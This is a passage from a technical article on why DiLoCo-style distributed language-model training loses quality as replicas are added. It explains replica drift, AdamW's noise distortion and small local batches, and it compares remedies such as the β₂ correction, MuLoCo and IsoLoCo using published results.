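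The extra compute needed to make up the difference is a better measure. In Charles and colleagues' synchronous runs, going from 180 million to 335 million parameters took about 3.5 times the compute and lowered the loss by 5.6%. At that rate, a synchronous run needs roughly a quarter more compute to lower its loss by 1%, and about two-thirds more to lower it by 2.4%, the penalty with eight replicas.

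Horoi and colleagues trained a 512-million-parameter model on 64 replicas and reached a loss of 2.863. A 178-million-parameter model trained synchronously on the same dataset reached 2.881 with about one-eighth of the compute. Splitting the larger run across 64 replicas thus cancelled nearly all the benefit of its extra compute. In the repeat by Belilovsky and colleagues, the larger model reached 2.958 on 96 replicas, worse than the smaller model's synchronous result of 2.880.

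## Why the averaged update gets worse with more replicas

Two mechanisms could make the average of many replicas' updates worse than one synchronous update. The older explanation is that the replicas drift apart during the H steps between averagings, so each computes its gradients at a different point. The newer explanation is that AdamW rescales each replica's gradients before the replicas average their changes, which gives a different result from rescaling the averaged gradient. Drift needs at least two steps between averagings, whereas AdamW's effect appears after one, so an experiment with H = 1 can show AdamW's effect without drift.

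### How drift does harm

All replicas begin a round with the same weights but draw different batches, so their weights differ slightly after one step. *Is Local SGD Better than Minibatch SGD?* (Woodworth, Bullins et al., 2020) bounds how far they spread when the inner optimizer is plain SGD and the problem is convex. After k steps, the average squared distance between a replica and the mean of all replicas is at most proportional to η²kσ², where η is the learning rate and σ² is the variance of the noise in one replica's gradient. This bound grows linearly with k, as the average squared distance does in a random walk.

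Spreading the replicas out does no damage if the loss is quadratic, meaning its curvature is the same everywhere. The gradient then changes linearly with the weights, so the average of the gradients at several points equals the gradient at the average point. Woodworth and colleagues proved that on such problems local SGD has the same worst-case guarantee as a synchronous run with the same number of steps and a noise variance of σ²/M, no matter how rarely the replicas average.

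The harm comes from varying curvature. Woodworth and colleagues give an example with a single weight x, whose loss is x² when x is negative and 2x² when x is positive, so the best value is 0. Suppose random noise adds either 1 or −1 to each gradient, the learning rate is 0.1, and an unlimited number of replicas start at 0.

| Step | Positions of the replicas | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Start | all at 0 | 0 |
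| 1 | half at 0.1, half at −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | a quarter each at 0.16, 0.02, −0.04 and −0.18 | −0.01 |
| 3 | eight different positions | −0.017 |

In the second step, the replicas on the steep side move back towards 0 by 0.04 on average, and those on the gentle side by only 0.02, so the mean shifts to the gentle side. Adding replicas can't correct this shift, because each one drifts the same way on average. A synchronous run with unlimited replicas would stay at 0, because the noise would cancel at every step.

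### The local SGD bound

Woodworth and colleagues turned this into a limit on the error of local SGD for convex problems:

E[F(x̂) − F(x\*)] ≤ c · min{ HB²/(KR) + σB/√(MKR) + (Hσ²B⁴)^(1/3) / (K^(1/3) R^(2/3)), HB²/(KR) + σB/√(KR) }

The left side is the expected gap between the loss that local SGD reaches with a well-chosen constant learning rate and the lowest possible loss. On the right, c is a constant. Several letters differ in meaning from their use elsewhere:

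| Symbol in the bound | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M | Number of replicas |
| K | Inner steps between two averagings (elsewhere H) |
| R | Number of rounds |
| H | Largest curvature of the loss |
| B | Limit on the distance from the starting point to the best weights |
| σ | Typical size of the noise in one replica's gradient |

The first three terms have separate causes:

- **HB²/(KR)** is the error from not having travelled far enough. It falls as each replica takes more steps.
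- **σB/√(MKR)** is the error from random batches. MKR is the total number of gradients that all replicas compute, so more replicas reduce this term.
- **(Hσ²B⁴)^(1/3) / (K^(1/3) R^(2/3))** is the cost of drift, and it does not contain M.

The alternative after the comma is the guarantee for one machine that works alone. The bound takes whichever is smaller.

Averaging over more replicas thus reduces the random error but not the drift term. Woodworth and colleagues also constructed a problem on which local SGD with any fixed learning rate has a similar error that is also independent of M, so the term does not come only from a weakness in the proof. In their experiment with logistic regression, a simple classification method, using more machines had no significant effect on local SGD at a given K.

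All of this assumes that σ stays the same as replicas join, which is true if each keeps its full local batch. In the split-batch design each replica gets 1/M of the global batch, and the variance of its gradient noise is M times as large. If σ₁ is the noise in a gradient computed on the whole global batch, then σ² = Mσ₁², and two of the terms change:

- The random-batch term becomes σ₁B/√(KR). The benefit of averaging over M replicas exactly offsets their extra noise.
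- The drift term becomes M^(1/3) (Hσ₁²B⁴)^(1/3) / (K^(1/3) R^(2/3)). It doubles between 1 replica and 8, and doubles again between 8 and 64.

Drift can therefore explain why the penalty rises with M when the training budget is fixed, but it explains the size of the rise less well. In the 178-million-parameter runs by Horoi and colleagues, the penalty grew about 4.5-fold, from 2.4% with 8 replicas to 10.9% with 64. However, the bound is only an upper limit for convex problems and plain SGD, so a mismatch in growth rate does not rule out drift.

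### A penalty on quadratic problems

In Agarwala's linear-regression formula, noise that builds on earlier noise causes a penalty with plain SGD even though the overall loss is quadratic. This noise arises because the curvature differs from batch to batch, so after one batch pushes a replica off course, the noise from the next batch is different. The guarantee for quadratic problems limits only the worst case for a given noise variance, so individual runs can still differ in this way.

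Agarwala also derived a partial remedy. Dividing the inner learning rate by √M and multiplying the outer one by √M cancels the growth in the noise coefficients. With eight replicas, the inner learning rate becomes about 2.8 times smaller and the outer one about 2.8 times larger. With this rule, training progressed similarly over a range of replica counts, both in numerical tests on linear regression and in a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits. The results no longer matched when M or the learning rate was large. The increase in the outer rate is consistent with the finding by Charles and colleagues that DiLoCo needs a larger outer learning rate as replicas are added.

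### Averaging after AdamW

Unlike plain SGD, AdamW can cause a penalty in a single step. Suppose two replicas start the step with the same weights and optimizer state, with a gradient average m of 1 and a squared-gradient average v of 4. Let β₁ be 0.9 and β₂ be 0.95, and ignore the learning rate and weight decay.

| | Gradient | New m | New v | Update, m/√v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replica 1 | 9 | 1.8 | 7.85 | 0.64 |
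| Replica 2 | −7 | 0.2 | 6.25 | 0.08 |
| Average of the two updates | | | | 0.36 |
| Synchronous training | 1 | 1.0 | 3.85 | 0.51 |

The split run moves the weight 29% less than synchronous training does. Synchronous training averages the gradients before squaring, so most of the noise cancels and v stays small. In the split run, each replica squares its own noisy gradient. Squares are never negative, so the noise can't cancel, which makes v larger and the step smaller.

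A higher learning rate would correct the update to this weight but make the updates to others too large. If both replicas compute a gradient of 1 for a second weight in the same state, they both move it by 0.51, as synchronous training would. Synchronous training moves the two weights equally, but the split run moves the noisy one only about 70% as far as the quiet one, which changes the direction of the update as well as its length.

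With a fixed global batch size, adding replicas makes local gradients noisier and increases the discrepancy. Belilovsky and colleagues proved an upper bound on the average one-step error. The bound grows in proportion to M − 1 if β₂ stays fixed, but a longer memory in v can limit this growth.

### One step between averagings

Belilovsky and colleagues tested how much of the penalty this effect causes by training the 178-million-parameter model with H = 1. The replicas averaged their weights after each of the 6,775 steps, so they always computed gradients at the same point and could not drift. Each replica kept its own AdamW state, and the outer step was plain averaging without momentum. Such a run saves no communication and is useful only for diagnosis.

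The synchronous loss was 2.880. The last column of the table comes from Horoi and colleagues, who also trained the model with H = 30 and plain SGD as the outer optimizer. Their synchronous loss was 2.881. The numbers in brackets are the loss penalties.

| Replicas | H = 1, plain averaging | H = 30, Nesterov momentum | H = 30, no outer momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.932 (+1.8%) | 2.952 (+2.5%) | 2.990 (+3.8%) |
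| 16 | 2.969 (+3.1%) | 3.012 (+4.6%) | 3.064 (+6.4%) |
| 32 | 3.050 (+5.9%) | 3.080 (+6.9%) | 3.178 (+10.3%) |
| 64 | 3.157 (+9.6%) | 3.208 (+11.4%) | 3.357 (+16.5%) |

At 64 replicas, the run with a single local step, which rules out drift, lost 0.277, compared with 0.328 for standard DiLoCo. By this comparison, 67% to 85% of the penalty is present without drift, depending on the number of replicas.

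That figure probably overstates AdamW's share, because the standard runs benefited from outer momentum and the H = 1 runs did not. When neither set of runs uses momentum, the one-step loss accounts for 48% to 58% of the penalty at H = 30. This range is probably too low, because Horoi and colleagues kept β₂ at 0.95 instead of raising it as they added replicas, as Belilovsky and colleagues did. The fixed β₂ should make the H = 30 runs without momentum look somewhat worse than they need to. The true share for this model plausibly lies between the two estimates. Either way, a large part of the penalty arises without any drift.

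The outer optimizer affects the results enough that finer conclusions need caution. With Muon, a different inner optimizer, the loss at 64 replicas was 3.417 at H = 1 and 3.099 at H = 30. Drift can't cause this improvement, and Belilovsky and colleagues suspect that Muon benefits more than other optimizers from outer momentum. They also tuned the runs with 8 and 64 replicas directly but interpolated the settings for 16 and 32.

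### Systematic error and noise

An averaged update can differ from a synchronous one in two ways. It can be wrong on average, as in the AdamW example, or it can be right on average but vary too much with the choice of batches. Belilovsky and colleagues separate these for any direction q in the space of weights:

E[(q·(αΔ − d))²] = (q·b)² + α² qᵀCq

Here Δ is the average of the replicas' changes over a round, and d is the expected change under synchronous training from the same starting point. The factor α rescales the whole update, as a different learning rate would. The vector b = αE[Δ] − d is the systematic error that remains after this rescaling, and C describes how much Δ varies from one draw of the data to another. The first term on the right is called the mean mismatch, and the second is called the stochastic error.

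For example, suppose synchronous training would move a weight by 0.50 on average, while the replicas' averaged update moves it by 0.40 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25. With α = 1, the mean mismatch is 0.10² = 0.010 and the stochastic error is 0.25² = 0.0625, so the mismatch is 16% of the stochastic error.

Belilovsky and colleagues measured the two terms in the 178-million-parameter model after 75 rounds, about a third of the way through training. Starting from the same weights and optimizer state each time, they repeatedly ran one round of 30 steps with eight replicas and 30 synchronous steps on the same data. For each of 63 weight matrices, they used 16 repetitions to find the direction in which the averaged update varied most and another 24 to measure both errors along that direction. The mean mismatch was 19% of the stochastic error with AdamW and between 7.5% and 14% with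 three other inner optimizers.

This comparison used the noisiest direction, which favours noise, but the result also holds over each whole matrix, where AdamW's mismatch was only 6.7% of its noise. Because the replicas took 30 steps, the mismatch includes AdamW's own bias and any systematic shift from drift, like the one in the single-weight example.

A small mismatch in one round could still matter over a whole run, because noise differs from round to round and partly cancels, while an error that keeps pointing the same way adds up. After n such rounds, the squared mismatch grows by a factor of n² and the squared noise by n. Starting from 19%, the two would be equal after about five rounds, unless later gradients corrected the error. The measurements also used only eight replicas, all with the same optimizer state, which removes one source of mismatch found in real runs. They show that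 noise dominates within a round, but not that it causes most of the final penalty.

### How little the replicas' updates agree

Douillard and colleagues measured the noise in another way for *Streaming DiLoCo*, using the cosine similarity between the replicas' pseudo-gradients. A value of 1 means two updates point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The similarity was about 0.1 at the start, close to 0 for most of training, and about −0.1 at the end.

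If M updates of equal length are all at right angles to each other, their average is 1/√M times as long as each one. For 8 replicas that is 35% of the original length, and for 64 it is 12.5%. This gives a simple reason why the best outer learning rate rises with M.

Replicas can still learn something in common when the similarity is near zero, because a small shared component can persist from round to round while the much larger individual parts cancel. The similarity also does not predict the penalty, since it was lower in larger models, which lose less when training is split. The negative values at the end are harder to interpret, because independent noise around a common update would give a similarity of zero or more. Douillard and colleagues associate them with a final phase in which the weights mostly fluctuate.

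### Noise in the steepest directions

The direction of the noise matters more than its total amount. Near a given point, a small error along one direction raises the loss by about half the curvature in that direction times the square of the error. The same amount of noise is therefore much more harmful in a high-curvature direction than in a flat one.

AdamW evens out the noise across individual weights but does not remove the correlations between them. Suppose the noise in two weights has a correlation of 0.9. After AdamW scales the noise in each weight to a variance of 1, almost all of it still lies in one direction, with a variance of 1.9 along the diagonal on which the weights move together and 0.1 along the diagonal on which they move apart.

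Belilovsky and colleagues quantify such concentration, or anisotropy, with

a² = d Σλᵢ² / (Σλᵢ)² − 1

where the λᵢ are the noise variances along d perpendicular directions. Noise spread evenly over two directions, 5 and 5, gives a = 0, and noise of 9 and 1 gives a = 0.8. They measured a at 64 replicas for six weight matrices with a combined 11.4 million weights, again after 75 rounds. For each replica, they restarted training 32 times from the same saved state with fresh data and recorded how the updates varied.

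With AdamW, *a* was 35 after one step and 11 after 30. This is equivalent to spreading the noise evenly over only about 9,000 of the 11.4 million directions after one step, or about 93,000 after 30. For the other inner optimizers in this test, *a* was between 0.43 and 3.8. AdamW's noise is already concentrated after one step, which is consistent with the penalty in the H = 1 experiment.

They then compared the curvature along the direction in which a replica's one-step update varied most with the average curvature along 16 random directions. With AdamW, the curvature along the noisiest direction was 86 to 170 times the random average at 8 replicas, and 460 to 730 times at 64. Each range covers two replicas. AdamW concentrates its noise where errors raise the loss most, and this tendency strengthens as local batches shrink.

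These measurements come from one checkpoint of one model. Each optimizer had trained its own model, so a difference between optimizers may partly reflect differences between the trained models. Belilovsky and colleagues note that the anisotropy measurement does not show how much the concentrated noise contributes to the final loss.

An experiment by Horoi and colleagues comes closer to a causal test. Any change to a weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. In their runs with eight replicas, a few patterns dominated the averaged pseudo-gradient. They altered the strengths before the outer step and trained the 178-million-parameter model again:

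| Change to the averaged pseudo-gradient | Loss |
|---|---|
| None (standard DiLoCo) | 2.950 |
| Raise the weak patterns to the average strength | 2.931 |
| Reduce the strong patterns to the average strength | 2.894 |
| Set all patterns to the average strength | 2.889 |

Reducing the strong patterns gave 92% of the improvement from setting every pattern to the average strength. So the dominant directions in the averaged update do some harm, although they contain useful progress as well as noise. Equalizing the patterns also improved a single replica, from 2.869 to 2.842, which is a little under half of the improvement with eight, so not all of the gain comes from repairing the effects of splitting.

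### More replicas compared with longer separation

With the total number of steps and the global batch fixed, the drift term in the upper bound is proportional to (MK)^(1/3), where M is the number of replicas and K is the number of inner steps. Doubling either one raises the term by the same amount. If drift were the main cause, the bound therefore suggests that the number of inner steps should matter about as much as the number of replicas.

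In the runs by Horoi and colleagues, averaging one-eighth as often did only about as much damage as doubling the replicas from 8 to 16, so the experiments do not show this balance.

Drift theory alone could account for part of this imbalance. Woodworth and colleagues proved a lower bound whose drift term doesn't depend on K once the total number of steps is fixed, and they suspect that the truth lies between their two bounds. But the H = 1 experiment offers a more direct explanation. AdamW's distortion occurs at every step, so averaging the replicas more often can't remove it.

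Douillard and colleagues compared the two changes at smaller replica counts with Streaming DiLoCo, holding the training compute fixed for each model size.

| Model size | M = 2, H = 30 | M = 2, H = 100 | M = 4, H = 30 | M = 4, H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.53 | 3.56 | 3.60 | 3.64 |
| 100 million | 3.21 | 3.22 | 3.25 | 3.29 |
| 200 million | 2.98 | 3.00 | 3.02 | 3.05 |
| 300 million | 2.81 | 2.83 | 2.84 | 2.87 |
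| 500 million | 2.67 | 2.69 | 2.70 | 2.73 |
| 1 billion | 2.48 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.53 |

At every size, doubling the replicas did at least as much damage as more than tripling the interval. If the runs with four replicas also used a larger global batch, as the longer runs did, some of that damage came from taking fewer steps.

At all six sizes, the longer interval also raised the loss slightly more with four replicas than with two, though each difference is only 0.01 to 0.03, near the limit of the rounding. The gap was also wider at higher counts in the runs without outer momentum, where going from H = 1 to H = 30 added about 0.06 to the loss with 8 replicas and 0.20 with 64, although the two sets of runs treated β₂ differently. Drift theory predicts this, since noisier replicas drift further in the same number of steps. Infrequent averaging would therefore do more harm for a developer with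 many sites than for one with a few, on top of the loss that AdamW causes at every step.

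## The batch size left to each replica

Adding replicas to a compute-matched test with a fixed global batch both divides the training among more separate copies and leaves each copy with less text per step. Horoi and colleagues trained their 178-million-parameter model on about 524,000 tokens per step, or 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Each replica gets 32 sequences when there are eight replicas, 4 when there are 64, and 2 when there are 128.

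Small slices of the batch do no harm in synchronous training, because the chips combine their gradients before the optimizer updates the weights. In DiLoCo, each replica's optimizer uses only the gradients from its own slice. The experiment with H = 1 doesn't separate the two changes. It prevents drift, but with 64 replicas, each replica still trains on only four sequences per step.

Large models train on much bigger batches than small models do. If tiny local batches cause most of the penalty, experiments on small models exaggerate how much training degrades as sites are added.

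### Why the global batch can't simply grow

Raising the global batch in proportion to M keeps each replica's batch the same size, but it reduces the number of steps if the number of training tokens is fixed. A global batch eight times as large leaves one-eighth as many steps. At some point, the greater accuracy of each step no longer makes up for having fewer of them.

Suppose the noise in the gradient of a single sequence is 16 times as large as the true gradient. Averaging over b sequences divides the noise by √b, so the ratio of noise to true gradient becomes r = 16/√b. If the loss curves equally in all directions and the learning rate is optimal, one step makes 1/(1 + r²) of the progress of a noiseless step. The table applies this formula to 16,384 sequences of training data, on the assumption that the gradient does not change between steps.

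| Batch (sequences) | Noise ratio r | Progress per step | Steps | Total progress (noiseless steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 6% | 1,024 | 60 |
| 64 | 2 | 20% | 256 | 51 |
| 256 | 1 | 50% | 64 | 32 |
| 1,024 | 0.5 | 80% | 16 | 13 |
| 4,096 | 0.25 | 94% | 4 | 4 |

Quadrupling the batch size cuts the number of steps to a quarter. This reduces progress by only 15% when the batch grows from 16 sequences to 64, but by about 70% when it grows from 1,024 to 4,096, because the noise was already small at 1,024.

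The critical batch size is the largest batch size that trains a model nearly as well as the best one does on the same data. Thérien and colleagues define "nearly as well" as a final loss no more than 1% higher. They cite a 2018 hypothesis by McCandlish and colleagues that the critical batch size is the point where a larger batch no longer meaningfully reduces gradient noise. They also cite a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that the critical batch size grows mainly with the amount of training data, not with model size.

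### The best global batch for M replicas

Charles and colleagues measured how the best global batch changes with M. For each model size and replica count, they fitted a parabola to the loss as a function of the logarithm of the batch size and took its lowest point as the best batch. They then fitted a formula to these points:

B = 0.00709 × N^0.4695 × M^0.3399

From one replica to eight, the best global batch size roughly doubles, so the local batch falls to about a quarter of its single-replica size. If the trend continued to 64 replicas, the global batch would quadruple and the local batch would fall to one-sixteenth, compared with one sixty-fourth if the global batch were fixed. Choosing the best global batch for each number of replicas therefore slows the decline in local batch size but does not stop it.

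The absolute values are less certain. Charles and colleagues say they measure batches in tokens, but for 2.4 billion parameters and one replica the formula gives about 180, less than a tenth of a full sequence. The unit is probably sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, which would make that batch about 370,000 tokens. The formula is also approximate. When they fitted it without the 2.4-billion-parameter runs, its predictions of the best batch sizes at that scale were off by about 20% on average.

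If the formula measures batch size in sequences, it gives a best global batch for a 178-million-parameter model of about 53 sequences with one replica, 107 with eight, 218 with 64 and 276 with 128. The 256 sequences that Horoi and colleagues used throughout would be close to ideal for their largest replica counts and too many for their smallest. A larger global batch would probably not have prevented the poor results with 64 or 128 replicas. This is only a rough check, because it extends the formula far beyond eight replicas and applies it to models trained on different text.

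The penalty also depends on the batch size used for the comparison. In Charles and colleagues' tests, synchronous training performed worse than even eight-replica DiLoCo at large enough batch sizes. A developer who chooses a very large batch to finish sooner may therefore see little or no penalty from splitting the run, although both versions would use their data inefficiently.

### AdamW's memory in small batches

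AdamW keeps a running average of squared gradients, v. With β₂ = 0.95, a past gradient's influence on v halves every 13.5 steps. In that many steps, each replica processes 432 sequences if there are eight replicas, but only 54 if there are 64.

An average over so little text is unreliable. For example, a weight may matter only for a topic found in one sequence out of 100. With 32 sequences per step, the topic appears in a replica's batch about every three steps, and v falls by about 15% between appearances. With four sequences per step, it appears about every 25 steps, and v falls by more than 70%. The size of the weight's next step then depends heavily on how long ago the topic last appeared, which differs from replica to replica.

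Belilovsky and colleagues correct for this by lengthening the memory as the local batch shrinks:

β₂(M) = β₂(M₀)^(M₀/M)

Here M₀ is a replica count for which a good value of β₂ is already known. If β₂ is 0.95 at eight replicas, its value at 64 is 0.95^(8/64), or about 0.994. This keeps the half-life of v constant when measured in sequences instead of steps.

| Replicas | Local batch (sequences) | Corrected β₂ | Half-life in steps | Half-life in sequences, corrected | Half-life in sequences, β₂ = 0.95 |
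|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 0.950 | 13.5 | 432 | 432 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.975 | 27 | 432 | 216 |
| 32 | 8 | 0.987 | 54 | 432 | 108 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.994 | 108 | 432 | 54 |
| 128 | 2 | 0.997 | 216 | 432 | 27 |

The rule comes from work on ordinary, unsplit training. Belilovsky and colleagues credit it to Marek and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that Adam trains stably on very small batches if the half-life of v stays fixed in tokens.

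A longer memory also weakens the distortion that arises because each replica squares its own noisy gradient. If all replicas start a step with the same v, that step raises their average v above the synchronous value by an expected

(1 − β₂)(M − 1)σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the synchronous gradient. With β₂ at 0.95, the excess is 0.35σ² for eight replicas and 3.15σ² for 64. The corrected β₂ reduces the second figure to 0.40σ².

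That calculation covers one step from a shared state. In training, each replica keeps its own v from round to round, and v settles near the average square of that replica's noisy gradients whatever the value of β₂. The correction makes v steadier but can't lower it to the synchronous level.

### Testing the correction

Belilovsky and colleagues tested the rule on the 512-million-parameter model with 64 replicas, using the settings that Horoi and colleagues had published for eight replicas and changing only β₂. DiLoCo's loss fell from 2.884 to 2.849. This reduced the penalty relative to their synchronous loss of 2.646 by about one-seventh, from 9.0% to 7.7%. The loss of a DiLoCo variant that equalizes the patterns in the averaged update fell by nearly as much, from 2.734 to 2.702.

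Tuning β₂ separately at each replica count for the 178-million-parameter model helped DiLoCo and the equalizing variant, which use AdamW for all weights, more than it helped a version that uses AdamW only outside the hidden layers. This fits the explanation that AdamW's running average causes the degradation.

Other figures suggest a smaller benefit. Horoi and colleagues reached 2.863 with the same model and replica count by retuning the inner learning rate while leaving β₂ at 0.95. Retuning alone therefore recovered more than half of the improvement, and the corrected run was only 0.5% better than theirs.

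Belilovsky and colleagues' main results are also hard to reconcile with this test. Belilovsky and colleagues state that those runs already use the rule, yet their AdamW run on 64 replicas reached only 2.881, almost the same as the uncorrected 2.884. For the smaller model, their losses from 8 to 64 replicas were all slightly higher than those of Horoi and colleagues, who did not use the rule. Differences in tuning may explain this, since Belilovsky and colleagues interpolated the settings for some replica counts. The correction adds no overhead and probably helps, but how much is uncertain.

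At low replica counts, β₂ seems to matter little, because the penalties Charles and colleagues measured with 0.99 nearly match those Horoi and colleagues measured with 0.95.

### Comparing runs with the same local batch

Horoi and colleagues used a global batch of 1,024 sequences for the 512-million-parameter model, four times as many as for the smaller model. Readers can therefore compare runs that had the same local batch but different numbers of replicas.

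| Local batch (sequences) | 178M: replicas | 178M: penalty | 512M: replicas | 512M: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2 | 0.0% | 8 | 1.6% |
| 64 | 4 | 1.0% | 16 | 2.8% |
| 32 | 8 | 2.4% | 32 | 5.1% |
| 16 | 16 | 4.3% | 64 | 8.7% |

In every row, the run with four times as many replicas has the higher penalty, even though its model is larger and larger models usually have lower penalties. So the number of sequences per replica can't be the only cause of the penalty, or even the main one in these runs.

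The difference between the two penalties grows from 1.6 percentage points in the first row to 4.4 in the last. Small local batches may make extra replicas more harmful, but the replica counts also rise from row to row and could produce the same pattern on their own.

Keeping the local batch constant doesn't stop the gap with synchronous training from widening as replicas are added, and theory suggests why. Belilovsky and colleagues' bound on AdamW's average one-step error is proportional to (M − 1)σ², where M is the number of replicas. If s² is the noise variance in one replica's gradient, then σ² = s²/M, and the bound is proportional to (1 − 1/M)s². With a constant local batch, it rises by only about 12% between 8 replicas and 64. The gap can still widen because the larger global batch lets the synchronous run take larger steps, which the replicas can't do.

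The local batch may still have some effect. At each replica count from 8 to 64, the larger model's penalty was about 20 to 35% lower than the smaller model's. The larger model had three times as many parameters and four times as many sequences per replica, so these runs can't show which of the two helped.

### Local batches in very large runs

The largest batch that Thérien and colleagues describe is 16 million tokens. They used it to train a 15-billion-parameter model as a single replica, with Muon as the inner optimizer. That was 4 to 16 times the batch size of the best-performing baselines, which therefore used 1 to 4 million tokens. The next table divides such batches among sites with one replica each. The 64-million-token batch is hypothetical and represents a much larger run.

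| Global batch (tokens) | Sequences of 2,048 tokens | Per replica, 8 sites | Per replica, 64 sites | Per replica, 512 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 524,000 | 256 | 32 | 4 | less than 1 |
| 4 million | 2,048 | 256 | 32 | 4 |
| 16 million | 8,192 | 1,024 | 128 | 16 |
| 64 million | 32,768 | 4,096 | 512 | 64 |

With a global batch of 16 million tokens, each of 64 sites would train on 128 sequences per step, the same number each replica had in the 178-million-parameter experiments with two replicas. Even with β₂ at 0.95, the half-life of v would cover about 1,700 sequences, so the part of the penalty that comes from estimating v on a handful of sequences would probably disappear. Correcting β₂ removed 1.3 of the penalty's 9.0 percentage points in the test with 512 million parameters and 64 replicas, which gives a rough estimate of that part's size.

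A larger global batch would not change how noisy each replica's gradient is relative to the gradient of the whole batch. With 64 replicas, each gets one sixty-fourth of the batch, and its gradient has eight times as much noise as the synchronous gradient. If the developer has already chosen a global batch near the critical size, raising it further to help the replicas would waste data. A large run could therefore give every replica thousands of sequences and still lose quality because the replicas' updates are much noisier than synchronous ones.

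None of these groups has varied the number of replicas and the local batch separately in a run of that size. A direct test would be to train the same large model on 8 and 64 replicas at two or more global batch sizes, with a tuned synchronous baseline for each. If the gap to the baseline at 64 replicas shrank sharply as the local batch grew from a few sequences to a few hundred, the small-scale results would overstate the harm from using many sites. If the gap barely changed, the number of replicas itself would be the main problem.

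## Optimizers that reduce the penalty

AdamW concentrates each replica's noise in a few directions, where it does the most damage. MuLoCo replaces AdamW inside the replicas with the Muon optimizer, and two other variants of DiLoCo replace it with SOAP and SPlus, respectively. IsoLoCo keeps AdamW and corrects the averaged pseudo-gradient before the outer step. None of these four methods adds network traffic, because replicas never exchange optimizer state and IsoLoCo works on an average that DiLoCo already computes.

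### Singular values

A weight matrix turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. Suppose training changes a 2-by-2 weight matrix by adding a matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). For the input (1, 1), this change adds (9, 9) to the output, which is nine times the input. For the input (1, −1), it adds (1, −1), which is just the input itself. The factors 9 and 1 are the singular values of the change. Each belongs to a simple pattern, and the two patterns add up to the whole:

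| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × first pattern | 9 × (½, ½) | 9 × (½, ½) |
| 1 × second pattern | 1 × (½, −½) | 1 × (−½, ½) |
| Sum | (5, 4) | (4, 5) |

The singular value decomposition factors any matrix into UΣVᵀ, where V holds the input directions, U the matching output directions and Σ the singular values.

The change in the example affects the model's response to one kind of input nine times as much as its response to the other. Setting both singular values to 1 gives UVᵀ, here the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Setting both to their mean, 5, gives rows (5, 0) and (0, 5). Muon sets the singular values of every inner step to roughly 1, and IsoLoCo sets those of the averaged pseudo-gradient to their mean.

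### Muon inside each replica

At each inner step, Muon adds the new gradient to a decaying sum of past ones, evens out the singular values of that sum, and subtracts a scaled version of the result from the weights. MuLoCo uses Muon for the weight matrices of the hidden layers and AdamW for the remaining weights, such as those of the input and output layers.

Computing exact singular values at every step would be slow. Muon instead uses five rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. It first scales the matrix down to a standard size, and each round then turns every singular value s into

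3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

In the example, scaling turns 9 and 1 into 0.99 and 0.11. They become 0.71 and 0.37 after one round, 1.11 and 1.05 after two, and 0.70 and 0.75 after five. The final values are only roughly 1, but they are nearly equal, compared with the original ratio of nine to one.

Thérien and colleagues compared MuLoCo with standard DiLoCo on up to 16 replicas, using models from 150 million to 3.1 billion parameters. MuLoCo reached a lower loss at every replica count. Part of that lead has nothing to do with splitting, because Muon also beat AdamW by 0.8 to 1.6% in synchronous training. To remove this advantage, they compared each method with synchronous training under the same inner optimizer. With one or two replicas, DiLoCo then came out ahead, but with more than two, MuLoCo had the smaller penalty, and this held as the models grew. (The order reversed in their less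 carefully tuned 15-billion-parameter runs on 16 replicas.)

Belilovsky and colleagues later measured the same effect in the 178-million-parameter model. Muon's penalty was 1.0% with 8 replicas and 2.4% with 16, compared with 2.5% and 4.6% for AdamW.

Thérien and colleagues' explanation starts from the sum S of the averaged pseudo-gradient's singular values. They proved that

S = (√r / M) Σ ρηℓ

where the sum on the right runs over every inner step of every replica and r is the smaller dimension of the matrix. For each step, η is the learning rate, ℓ is the step's length, and ρ measures how closely its direction matches the pseudo-gradient after equalization. An exact Muon step always has length √r, so only the directions and the learning rate matter. AdamW's steps vary in length from replica to replica, and a replica that happens to take long steps has more influence on the average.

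In a 416-million-parameter model, Thérien and colleagues found that Muon's steps matched the final pseudo-gradient more closely than AdamW's did. Averaging also weakened the strongest patterns in the AdamW replicas' changes more as replicas were added. They note that these measurements fit their explanation but do not prove causation.

### Evening out the averaged pseudo-gradient

Horoi and colleagues arrived at IsoLoCo through model merging, which combines several fine-tuned versions of one model. A merge adds up each version's changes from the original, much as DiLoCo's outer step does. They tried five merging methods in place of plain averaging, with eight replicas and no outer momentum.

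| Way of combining the replicas' changes | Loss |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 2.990 |
| TIES (drops small changes and those with the minority sign) | 2.997 |
| DARE (drops changes at random) | 2.993 |
| TSV-M (separates the replicas' main patterns before adding them) | 3.160 |
| Iso-CTS (equalizes, but keeps some patterns of single replicas) | 2.986 |
| Iso-C (equalizes the singular values) | 2.929 |

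Only Iso-C helped much. IsoLoCo combines it with DiLoCo's usual Nesterov momentum. Once the replicas have averaged their pseudo-gradients, each round continues as follows:

1. For each weight matrix, decompose the averaged pseudo-gradient into UΣVᵀ.
2. Compute the mean of its singular values, σ̄.
3. Replace the pseudo-gradient with σ̄UVᵀ.
4. Pass the result to the outer optimizer.

Using the mean makes the size of the update depend on the replicas' own changes. When Horoi and colleagues instead scaled the equalized update by a factor that depends only on the matrix's shape, as Muon does, the loss with eight replicas was 3.005, worse than standard DiLoCo's 2.950.

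The next table shows IsoLoCo's losses and the penalties of both methods against synchronous AdamW.

| Replicas | IsoLoCo loss, 178M | DiLoCo penalty | IsoLoCo penalty | IsoLoCo loss, 512M | DiLoCo penalty | IsoLoCo penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.842 | −0.4% | −1.4% | 2.589 | −0.1% | −1.7% |
| 8 | 2.889 | +2.4% | +0.3% | 2.610 | +1.6% | −0.9% |
| 16 | 2.930 | +4.3% | +1.7% | 2.628 | +2.8% | −0.2% |
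| 32 | 2.992 | +6.8% | +3.9% | 2.676 | +5.1% | +1.6% |
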